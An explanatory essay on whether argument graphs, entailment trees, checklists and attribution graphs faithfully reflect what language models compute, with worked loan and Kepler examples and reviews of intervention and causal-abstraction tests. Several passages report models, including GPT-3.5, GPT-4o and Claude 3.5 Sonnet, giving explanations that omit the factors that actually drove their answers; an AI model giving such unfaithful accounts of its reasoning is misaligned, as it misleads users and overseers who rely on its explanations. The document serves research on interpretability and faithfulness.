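# Whether argument graphs and other structured explanations faithfully reflect what a model computes

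## What are structured explanations, and what would make one faithful?

A structured explanation accounts for an answer using separate items with stated relations between them. The items may be arguments in a graph, steps in a proof, facts on a path through a database or entries on a checklist. AI researchers have worked on such explanations for decades, at first mostly for systems that ran on explicit rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have revived interest in them because these models now answer questions in medicine, law and fact-checking, and their inner workings are very hard to read.

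Structured explanations are attractive in practice because they seem to offer a way to correct a system's verdict. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a doctor who corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who changes one mark on a grading rubric. Both will expect the final verdict to change accordingly, but it will do so only if the system used the checklist or rubric to reach it. A structure can also neatly justify a verdict that the system reached in some other way, and a reader cannot tell the difference by reading the structure.

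### Argument graphs and their relatives

In an argument graph, the nodes are claims and the edges show which claims support or attack others. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The top node is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", and a language model wrote one argument for it and one against. The supporting argument is that Kepler's works were once controversial, and the model gave it a score of 0.85. The attacking argument appeals to the lack of precise historical records and has a score of 0.70. An algorithm then combined the scores into a value of 0.75 for the claim. Because this is above the threshold of 0.5, the system answered "True".

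A graph like this is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. "Bipolar" refers to the two kinds of edge, support and attack. "Quantitative" refers to the base score, a number between 0 and 1 that each argument has before anything else in the graph affects it. A gradual semantics is a fixed rule that computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers. In a tree-shaped graph like the Kepler one, the rule starts with the arguments at the bottom and works up to the claim. Support raises the claim's strength and attack lowers it. The claim also has its own base score, either a neutral 0.5 or an estimate by the model, so its final strength doesn't depend only on the scores of the two arguments. The same graph always gives the same strengths.

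A proof tree has its conclusion at the root and its premises at the leaves, and each step upwards follows a rule of inference. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) loosens this idea for ordinary English. In one step, "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" and the fact that a mirror is a reflective object together entail that a mirror will reflect the light wave. A tree is valid if each node above the leaves is entailed by its children, where entailment covers whatever "a person would typically infer". Annotators built 1,840 such trees for school science questions, taking about twenty minutes per question. Unlike the Kepler graph, these trees have no attack edges, so every statement in them supports the conclusion.

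A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Knowledge Graphs* that the definition is still disputed. They define a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to "accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The graph becomes part of an explanation of an AI system only when someone picks out a path, a chain of triples that leads from an entity in the question to the answer, and presents it as the route the system took.

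The checklist is the simplest of these structures. In a chemistry grading task that Somov and colleagues use, a model fills in six to eight true-or-false entries about a student's answer. Each entry has a weight, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the entries marked true. This makes the checklist useful for experiments, because anyone can work out what the grade should be after changing one entry.

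### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. At each layer, every token's vector is updated with information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to score every entry in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how probable each entry is as the next token. The model selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

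Because the text is fed back in as input, whatever the model has written can influence what it writes next. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, relies on this. But the original question is fed back in too. If a model writes out both Kepler arguments and then the word "True", that word may depend on the arguments, or it may depend on the claim alone, through some association between Spain, forbidden books and early astronomers that the model learned in training. The procedure doesn't guarantee that later tokens depend on earlier ones in the way a reader would expect.

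Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) go further in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, claiming that ordinary training does not couple the text of an explanation to the computation in the hidden states. This is a little too strong for reasoning written before the answer, because that text is part of the input from which the model computes the answer. But training does not ensure that the content of the text matters in the way it appears to, and experiments have found written reasoning that omitted what had changed the answer. In the Kepler example, the chain of thought cited "available historical records" and concluded "False", the opposite of what the algorithm computed from the argument graph. Comparing the two explanations does not show what produced either one.

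### Faithfulness, and three things easily taken for it

Most researchers start from the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

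An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human ratings in any test of faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

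Correctness is another separate property, and it depends on facts about the world. The University of Toronto's *Cases 1 & 2* reports that Kepler got into trouble with the Roman censors, and the University of Cambridge's *Galileo and Books* reports that Spain was one of the few countries where the Church's Index of Prohibited Books had much effect. These facts make "True" the likelier answer, although trouble in Rome doesn't prove a ban in Spain. They don't help decide whether an explanation of "True" is faithful. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer must include whatever went wrong, so correcting what an explanation says about Kepler may make it less accurate about the model.

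Logical validity is not enough either. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. The Kepler graph is not valid, because plenty of controversial books escape a ban, but nobody built it to be a proof. Entailment trees come much closer to being valid, and they show how little validity has to do with faithfulness. Dalvi and colleagues gave their models the question together with the correct answer and asked for a tree connecting the answer to known facts. When the input included exactly the right facts, 35 per cent of the trees matched the annotators' version without error. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can write good derivations, not that it used them to find the answer, because the answer was in the input. Dalvi and colleagues wanted correct derivations and did not claim otherwise, but a reader who sees such a tree beneath a chatbot's answer could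 easily assume that it shows how the chatbot reached that answer.

"Reflects the true reasoning process" is a loose phrase, and nobody can lay the process beside the explanation and compare them. As the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions, and the verdicts vary with the task and the model. Madsen and colleagues try to pin the phrase down by turning it into a matter of prediction. Their definition is relative to a set of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the input or to the hidden states, and to a tolerance ξ. Suppose that an explanation implies that a certain intervention will change the score of an output token by Δ̂. Someone then makes the intervention, runs the model again and observes a change of Δ. The explanation passes if

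|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for the interventions in the set. They add that the model's training must have covered the altered states, because otherwise the experiment measures how the model reacts to input unlike anything it has met. For a model to count as interpretable by design they ask, among other things, for coverage: the explanation has to account for a stated share of the output and report the remainder. They drew up these conditions for a model of their own, and the conditions suit numerical explanations better than arguments in English. The central idea carries over all the same. A faithful explanation should tell a person what would happen if something in it were different.

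Defined this way, faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude. They argue that an explanation loses information because it simplifies, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Their argument is persuasive for a short summary of a network with billions of parameters, but much less so when the explanation is what a program evaluates, because then it need not be an approximation.

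### Reasons for a claim and causes of an output

These distinctions rest on an older one between justification and cause. An argument graph gives reasons why someone should believe a claim, while a record of computation shows what caused an output. Much of the confusion between the two comes from using the word "because" for both.

The terms used to analyze arguments almost all describe how a claim is justified. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme and illustrates it with a city debating protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add the lanes, and the grounds are that streets with them have fewer cyclist injuries. The warrant, often unspoken, is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim (especially on busy urban corridors), and a rebuttal names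 a case where the claim fails, such as a street where the lane would block emergency vehicles. None of these parts describes how a councillor who voted for the lanes reached that decision. This isn't a defect in GroundWork, because its users want a case that holds up, whatever its origin. They use the graph as a working document in which the language model proposes arguments and a person decides which to accept.

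Suppose a model answers "True" to the Kepler claim and offers these reasons: the Roman censors objected to Kepler, and their Index had effect in Spain, so a Spanish ban is likely. Now suppose the same model answers "True" to every sentence of the form "So-and-so's works were once banned in such-and-such a country". Its reasons would still make a decent case for the claim, but they would be a false account of why it answered "True".

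The actual graph from Freedman and colleagues has the reverse combination. A historian would accept neither of its arguments, but it accurately records the algorithm's calculation. The controversy over Kepler's works is a weak reason to think Spain banned them, and a shortage of records is a reason to hesitate but hardly evidence against a ban. Yet the algorithm did compute 0.75 from those two arguments and their scores.

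Rules that improve an argument graph can make it a less accurate record of what caused a model's answer. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written arguments into directed acyclic graphs, whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. The system forbids loops because a premise that rests on its own conclusion gives that conclusion no independent support. An optional step adds premises that the author left unstated. Another deletes a direct edge between two claims wherever a longer path already connects them. Both steps make the argument easier to assess. But adding a premise that played no part in the computation would make a causal record inaccurate. Deleting a direct edge might also remove the most interesting one in the graph, if it ran straight from the question to the answer and bypassed the reasons in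 between.

### Four ways a structure can relate to a model

What makes a structured explanation faithful therefore depends on where the structure came from and how, if at all, the system used it. In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) sorted argument-based explanations in a similar way. They called an explanation intrinsic if the system itself reasons with arguments, and post-hoc if someone constructs the arguments afterwards for a system that works differently. A post-hoc explanation may represent the system completely or only approximately. They acknowledged that the borders between these categories are not crisp. Their scheme predates the current generation of chatbots and has no obvious place for a structure that the model itself writes on the way to its answer, as language models now routinely do. With that case included, a structure can relate to the system in four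 ways: an algorithm evaluates the structure to give the answer; the model writes the structure and then answers; someone draws the structure from the model's text afterwards; or someone recovers it from the network.

When an algorithm evaluates the graph, as in the Kepler example, the explanation is faithful if the graph shown is the one the algorithm used, and if the graph and the rule are enough to reproduce the answer. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, a program whose rules are their own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a check. They note that researchers considered attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each token, inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this. The check is easy for a small graph and a published rule, but it covers only the step from the finished graph to the answer, not how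 the language model came to write "controversial" or to rate that argument at 0.85.

When a model writes a structure and then answers, no separate program makes the answer follow from the structure. Faithfulness therefore has to mean that the answer depends causally on what the structure contains, which is how Somov and colleagues define it. Agreement between the two is weak evidence, since a model can fill in a checklist, get the grade directly from the question, and happen to match the checklist's total. Changing the structure is a better test. If a model has written the Kepler graph and said it would follow the graph's scores, its answer should change to "False" when someone deletes the supporting argument. If it still answers "True", either it was getting its answer from somewhere else or it could not do the calculation, and an experimenter has to determine which.

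A graph that someone draws from a model's text afterwards is faithful to the computation only if the graph represents the text accurately, with the right claims and edges, and the text represents the computation accurately. Pirozelli and colleagues test their system on textbook arguments and on collections that people have annotated, which bears on accuracy to the text. People wrote those arguments, so the tests don't address whether a text reflects a model's computation. If a chatbot's reasoning leaves out the real cause of its answer, even a perfect diagram of that reasoning will leave it out too.

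The last relation starts from the hidden states and doesn't use the model's own account. Sometimes the translation is exact. For example, Čyras and colleagues describe an argument graph that is equivalent to the web of links behind PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, with pages and links as the arguments. For large language models, the translation is usually an approximation, such as an attribution graph, which shows internal features and their estimated influence on one another and on a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a well-known example in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for "Texas" becoming active before the answer "Austin". Šekrst and Geld argue that this graph was a hypothesis until the researchers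 suppressed the Texas feature, put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", which made it a finding.

A recovered structure is faithful when its nodes stand for states the network uses and its edges stand for influences that operate within it. Finding a piece of information in the hidden states is not enough, because the network may contain it without using it. In the Dallas case, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the original so that they could get readable features, and the graph describes the substitute. Šekrst and Geld accept that the swap to California still tested the original, whose output changed as predicted, but the features that the researchers manipulated belonged to the substitute.

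The names of the nodes also need checking. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, or whether a feature has the effect that the explanation assigns to it, from semantic faithfulness, or whether the description of the feature is right. Their example is a feature labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An explanation could predict exactly what happens to the output when someone turns the feature down, but a reader would still believe that only sports was involved.

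## How can one test whether a graph matches a computation?

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and each decision comes with a small graph. According to the graph, the model approves an application when the applicant has a job (A), has attached a payslip (B) and has no unpaid debts (D). An auditor can test whether the graph is faithful by checking the answer, the nodes, the edges and whether anything is missing.

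The answer is the easiest part to check. It matches if the graph's own rule gives the same decision as the model. The nodes match if each one stands for something the model uses, so a payslip node doesn't belong in the graph of a model that ignores payslips. The edges match if the influences run the way the graph draws them. A graph could have all the right nodes and still get an edge wrong, for example by showing that debts affect the decision directly when they affect it only by lowering a credit score. The graph is incomplete if it leaves out causes of the decision. If the model also rejects people from certain postcodes and the graph omits this, everything in the graph may be accurate, but it will still mislead a rejected applicant about why they were turned down.

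### Why agreement on past cases is not enough

Suppose that in the bank's records, everyone with a job attached a payslip and nobody else did. The model has learned to look only at A and D. The table compares the model with the graph on six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the applicant has debts, and both the graph and the model refuse.

| Job (A) | Payslip (B) | No debts (D) | In the records? | Graph: A, B and D | Model: A and D |
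|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | no | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse |

The graph and the model give the same decisions in the first four rows, which cover everything in the records. They differ in the fifth row, where the auditor takes an approved application and removes only the payslip. The graph's rule now gives a refusal but the model still approves, so the payslip node and its edge to the decision are wrong. The auditor has to choose a case that can expose this error. Adding a payslip to the application of someone without a job, as in the last row, would not expose it, because both the graph's rule and the model give a refusal.

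*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar situation with images of handwritten digits. Each image contained three digits, and the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit, so a network could get the right answer from shape or from colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on images held back for testing. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based answer on 26 per cent of the edits, the same rate as a rule based on hue. The paper also proves that more data of the same kind cannot remove the uncertainty if the combinations that would settle it never occur.

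Their remedy is to choose the edits deliberately. They start with a list of candidate accounts of the network, try an edit on which two of them disagree, and discard every account that the result contradicts. They stop when no edit within a fixed limit can separate the remaining accounts, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image. This provides a guarantee about untried edits, provided that the original list included a correct account. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning, although twenty more edits chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees. The auditor at the bank faces the same difficulty in checking whether a graph is complete. Tests designed to decide between two graphs may never change the postcode if neither graph includes it, so it helps to make some changes that no graph suggests.

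### Changing the input

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how faithful a model's explanations are by changing the input. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

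To do this systematically, they had a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to every version from the model under test. The causal effect of a concept is then

CE = average over the rewritten questions of D(P(answer | rewritten question) ‖ P(answer | original question)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. A faithful model should have a high EE for concepts with a high CE and a low EE for the rest, so the faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. Because 50 answers give a noisy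 estimate, a statistical model pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The scores below include 90 per cent intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
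| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is unreliable, and newer models have replaced all three. The individual questions are more informative. One described two men helping at a bake sale, a rich man checking the oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" because, it said, the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man asking for help. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.64 but the explanations never mentioned it, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and came up every time. Matton and colleagues suspect this effect of wealth comes from safety training, which steers models away from potentially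 harmful answers, so the unmentioned influence is not alarming in itself.

One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. Her vital signs had an effect of only 0.07 but appeared in almost every explanation.

Such an explanation can be treated as a graph in which every reason points straight to the answer. The graph is missing a cause if a concept has a large effect but the explanations don't mention it. It has a node that doesn't belong if they constantly mention a concept that has no effect, such as the bank's payslip. A single correlation doesn't distinguish these two errors, and it can be high even when something important is missing. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question even though its explanations almost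 never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The method also doesn't test edges between reasons, and it can fail when concepts are correlated. If the auditor removes the statement that an applicant has a job but leaves the payslip in, the model may infer the job from the payslip, and employment will seem to matter less than it does.

### Changing the written graph or the hidden states

If the model writes its graph before deciding, the auditor can instead change the payslip entry in the graph from "yes" to "no", much as Somov and colleagues do with their checklists. Removing the payslip from the application tests whether it affects the decision by any route, whereas editing the entry tests whether the decision depends on what the model wrote. If the decision depends on the payslip in the application but not on the graph, removing the payslip would affect the decision and editing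 the entry would not.

To see what happens inside the network, which neither change shows, researchers intervene on its hidden states. In ablation, they remove part of a hidden state, for instance by setting a value to zero or subtracting a feature, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on a second input, copy part of its hidden state, and paste it into the run on the first input. If the researchers have correctly identified the part that carries debt information, patching it from a heavily indebted applicant's run into a debt-free applicant's run should turn an approval into a refusal.

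Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used ablation to compare five open models answering directly with the same models answering after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of a large stock. For each question they listed the features active at the point of answering in both runs, and then subtracted these shared features from the hidden state of the direct run. Their measure is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer:

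Δp = P(answer | original state) − P(answer | state without the shared features).

The two runs generally shared many features, but the amount of overlap barely predicted whether those features mattered. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54 per cent had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated.

As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of randomly chosen other features. This had almost no effect, even when they matched the size of the removal, so the fall in probability did not come merely from damaging the network. To check completeness, they also removed extra features that were active only in the direct run, which added almost nothing to the effect of removing the shared ones. These results support the list of features as an account of one position in the network, but they don't show that the written reasoning is faithful. Wang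 and colleagues found that shared features with a large effect did not always appear in the text.

### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

Two graphs can give the same decision on every possible application but reach it through different intermediate steps. One might first combine the job and the payslip into "proven income" and then combine that with debts, while another first combines the payslip and the debts. Changing the application can't distinguish these graphs, so the auditor has to change the intermediate value instead.

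Causal abstraction is a theory of when a graph with intermediate nodes correctly describes a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level one, here the graph. The left side is the result of running the network under an intervention i and using τ to translate the resulting state into values for the graph's nodes. The right side is the result of running the graph under the corresponding intervention ω(i). If the two sides always agree, the graph correctly describes what the network does and what it would do under those interventions.

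Their small worked example is a network that receives four numbers. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two neurons have equal outputs exactly when x₁ = x₂. A graph node for "the first two numbers are the same" therefore corresponds to both neurons together, not to either one alone.

The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the graph predicts the network's output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as computing the output for one input, the base, while setting chosen variables to the values they would have for a second input, the source. Researchers do this in both the network and the graph, then compare the outputs. The share of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction*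 (2023) uses it to measure how closely a graph fits the network when the fit is imperfect.

In the loan example, suppose the graph has a node for proven income, which is true when A and B both hold, and approves an application when proven income and D both hold. The auditor has found a value h in the network that seems to correspond to this node, but h only copies A. The base is an approved application, and the source is an application from someone with no job, no payslip and no debts. Swapping in the source's value makes proven income false in the graph and h false in the network, so both give a refusal. The graph and the network agree on all sixteen base–source pairs that the auditor can form from the four combinations in the records, because h and proven income always have the same value in those records.

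The test fails only when the source application has a job and no payslip and the base application has no debts. The graph and the network agree on 56 of the 64 possible pairs of applications, or 87.5 per cent, even though the graph is wrong about one of its three inputs. Interventions on hidden states still need the right test inputs, and a high average may hide the one disagreement that matters.

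### Can any graph match any network?

A node in the graph seldom corresponds to particular neurons in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with the objects either alike in both pairs or different in both. Researchers found no group of neurons that matched "the first pair is alike", but they found a match after rotating the coordinates of the hidden state. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by training it to make as many interchange interventions as possible come out as the graph predicts.

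A match is weaker evidence when the translation has more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted translations, any algorithm can be matched to any network under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information in the input, and every layer must be able to lead to every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's nodes in the right order, and it must solve the task. If a hidden state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently elaborate translation can compute the value of any node from it. After a swap, the translation can convert the new value back into a hidden state that leads to whatever output the graph requires. The graph can therefore match even if the translation, rather than the network, performs the graph's computation.

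Their experiments went further than the theorem by matching an algorithm even to networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a single intermediate node for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear translation, the researchers reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. With linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's skill at the task.

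Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it refutes their account. A translation that passes the test gives real control over the network, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But they deny that all such implementations are explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that. Sutter and colleagues supply some evidence for this reply. Their translation had low accuracy when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, and they describe the perfect match in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. But their translations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a routine held-out test would have missed the problem.

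Another reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations or other linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false for some of it. The restriction also doesn't rule out every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, and nothing else in the network uses it. A linear translation can blend this unused neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping a man for a woman along the blended direction then changes "is" to "are", so the test wrongly indicates that the model has a rule linking gender to the verb. The team found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical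 agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The bank's model could produce the same illusion. Its hidden states may well record that an applicant attached a payslip, even if the decision never depends on it. A translation that blends this fact with the direction for employment would make the payslip look like a cause. The generalisation reply seems to me the most useful of these, but only if the new inputs break the associations on which the researchers trained the translation, for example by using new names in the mango sentences or applicants at the bank who have jobs but no payslips. Running the same search on a network with random weights is an easy further safeguard, since it shows how high the translation can score on an untrained network. Even if a graph passes all these tests, other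 graphs may pass them too, because several circuits can fit the same network.

### Unnatural inputs and states

An intervention is informative only if it changes the thing in question and little else. If the auditor deletes the word "payslip" and leaves a broken sentence, the model may refuse the application because the text looks garbled, and the auditor will attribute the refusal to the missing payslip. Many earlier tests deleted words or replaced them at random. Matton and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the questions so they still read naturally, though they report that the model sometimes made mistakes. For the medical questions, they only removed facts, because it is hard to say how changing a heart measurement from 30 to 35 should affect the answer.

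Editing a written graph has a similar weakness. If someone changes the payslip entry to "no" but the application still includes a payslip, the graph contradicts the application. A model that approves the loan anyway might be ignoring its graph, or it might be correcting what looks like an error.

Changing a hidden state can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting a value to zero can do this, and the later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to the network's ordinary decisions. Activation patching is safer because the pasted value comes from a real input, but the patched state combines parts of two runs, and that combination may not occur in normal use either. Madsen and colleagues handle missing input by training their model to reconstruct text in which some tokens are masked. Masked positions are then a normal part of the model's input, so masking a token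 later is a fair test of what that token contributed.

An auditor can still test the model on inputs outside the data. Nobody in the bank's records has a job but no payslip, so the auditor can expose the faulty graph only with an application from such a person. This is an ordinary document that the bank could receive, so the model's decision on it is a fair test.

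## What is explained when an algorithm computes the answer from an argument graph?

The bank's auditor needs so many tests because the graph is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs), introduced by Freedman and colleagues, avoid this separation by making the graph part of the system. The Kepler graph came from an ArgLLM. A fixed rule computes the verdict from the graph alone, so the verdict certainly depends on the graph. But the graph doesn't fully explain the verdict, because a language model still has to produce the arguments and the numbers.

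### From claim to verdict

In the first of its three stages, an ArgLLM asks a language model for one short argument for the claim and, separately, for one against it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no valid argument. The system can stop after these two arguments, with a graph of depth 1, or ask for arguments for and against each of them, which gives a graph of depth 2 with seven nodes, including the claim.

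In the second stage, the system shows the model each argument with the statement it supports or attacks. It then prompts the model to rate the argument as a percentage, considering both how well the argument bears on the statement and whether the argument is true. This percentage becomes the argument's base score. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's reported confidence that the claim is true.

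The third stage involves no language model. A gradual semantics called DF-QuAD (for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") combines the strengths of an argument's supporters into a single number, and does the same for its attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

F is zero for an empty list. If v₀ is the argument's base score, v_s its combined support and v_a its combined attack, then its final strength σ is

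σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a) if v_s ≥ v_a

σ = v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s) if v_a > v_s

When support outweighs attack, the strength rises from the base score towards 1, and the difference between support and attack determines how much of that distance it covers. When attack outweighs support, the strength falls towards 0 in the same way. The system answers "True" if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

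Extra supporters have a diminishing effect. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the argument that an animal is a zebra starts at 0.5 and has two supporters, stripes and a plant diet, each with a score of 0.5. Their combined support is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which raises the zebra argument to 0.875. With only one supporter, it would end at 0.75.

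### The Kepler verdict, recalculated

With a neutral base score, the Kepler claim gets

0.5 + (1 − 0.5)(0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

and counts as true. If a historian thinks the supporting argument weak and lowers its score to 0.40, the attack is now stronger, and the claim gets

0.5 − 0.5(0.70 − 0.40) = 0.35

and counts as false.

The published figure gives the claim a final score of 0.75 but does not state its base score. Solving v₀ + 0.15(1 − v₀) = 0.75 gives a base score of about 0.71. So the model had apparently given the claim that score before the two arguments were counted, and together they added only about 0.04.

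Both versions return "True", but the arguments decide the verdict only in the neutral version. In the published version, the claim would count as true with no arguments at all. The historian's correction would still change that verdict, but only just, since it lowers the claim's score to 0.49. A claim with a base score v₀ above 0.5 stays true unless attack outweighs support by at least 1 − 0.5/v₀. This margin is 0.29 for the Kepler claim and 0.44 for a claim that starts at 0.9. A reader who sees only the two arguments and their scores can't work any of this out or reproduce the 0.75, because the figure omits one number used in the calculation, the base score.

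The final number also depends on the choice of rule. Freedman and colleagues also tried quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers and passes the result through a curve that flattens small differences. If the Kepler claim starts out neutral, this rule gives it a strength of about 0.51. When a neutral claim has one argument on each side, both rules favour the argument with the higher score, so they always agree on the verdict. But the figure labels the claim's strength "confidence", and no fact about Kepler or Spain makes 0.575 a better measure of confidence than 0.51.

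### How accurate are the verdicts?

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams and includes background on the case. The table shows the published accuracies for graphs of depth 1, averaged over the seven language models they ran on all three sets.

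| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true-or-false question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought while offering faithful explanations. This is roughly right for the version in the last row. The neutral version, in which the arguments alone determine the answer, performs clearly worse than a direct question, and graphs of depth 2 did not close the gap. They tested GPT-4o, their largest model, only on MedClaim, where it scored 85 per cent with a direct question or a chain of thought and 74 per cent with a neutral graph.

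The third row is the most useful for judging the explanations because it uses the same confidence question that sets the claim's base score in the last row. The difference between the two rows is therefore what the arguments contributed. On average, they raised accuracy by about a point on the first two sets and lowered it by a point on the third. For GPT-3.5, accuracy was identical with and without arguments on all three. The largest gain was four points, for Mixtral on TruthfulClaim. Even where accuracy was equal, the arguments may have changed some verdicts, correcting as many as they spoiled. But most of the system's accuracy evidently comes from a single confidence score that the model gives without stating a reason.

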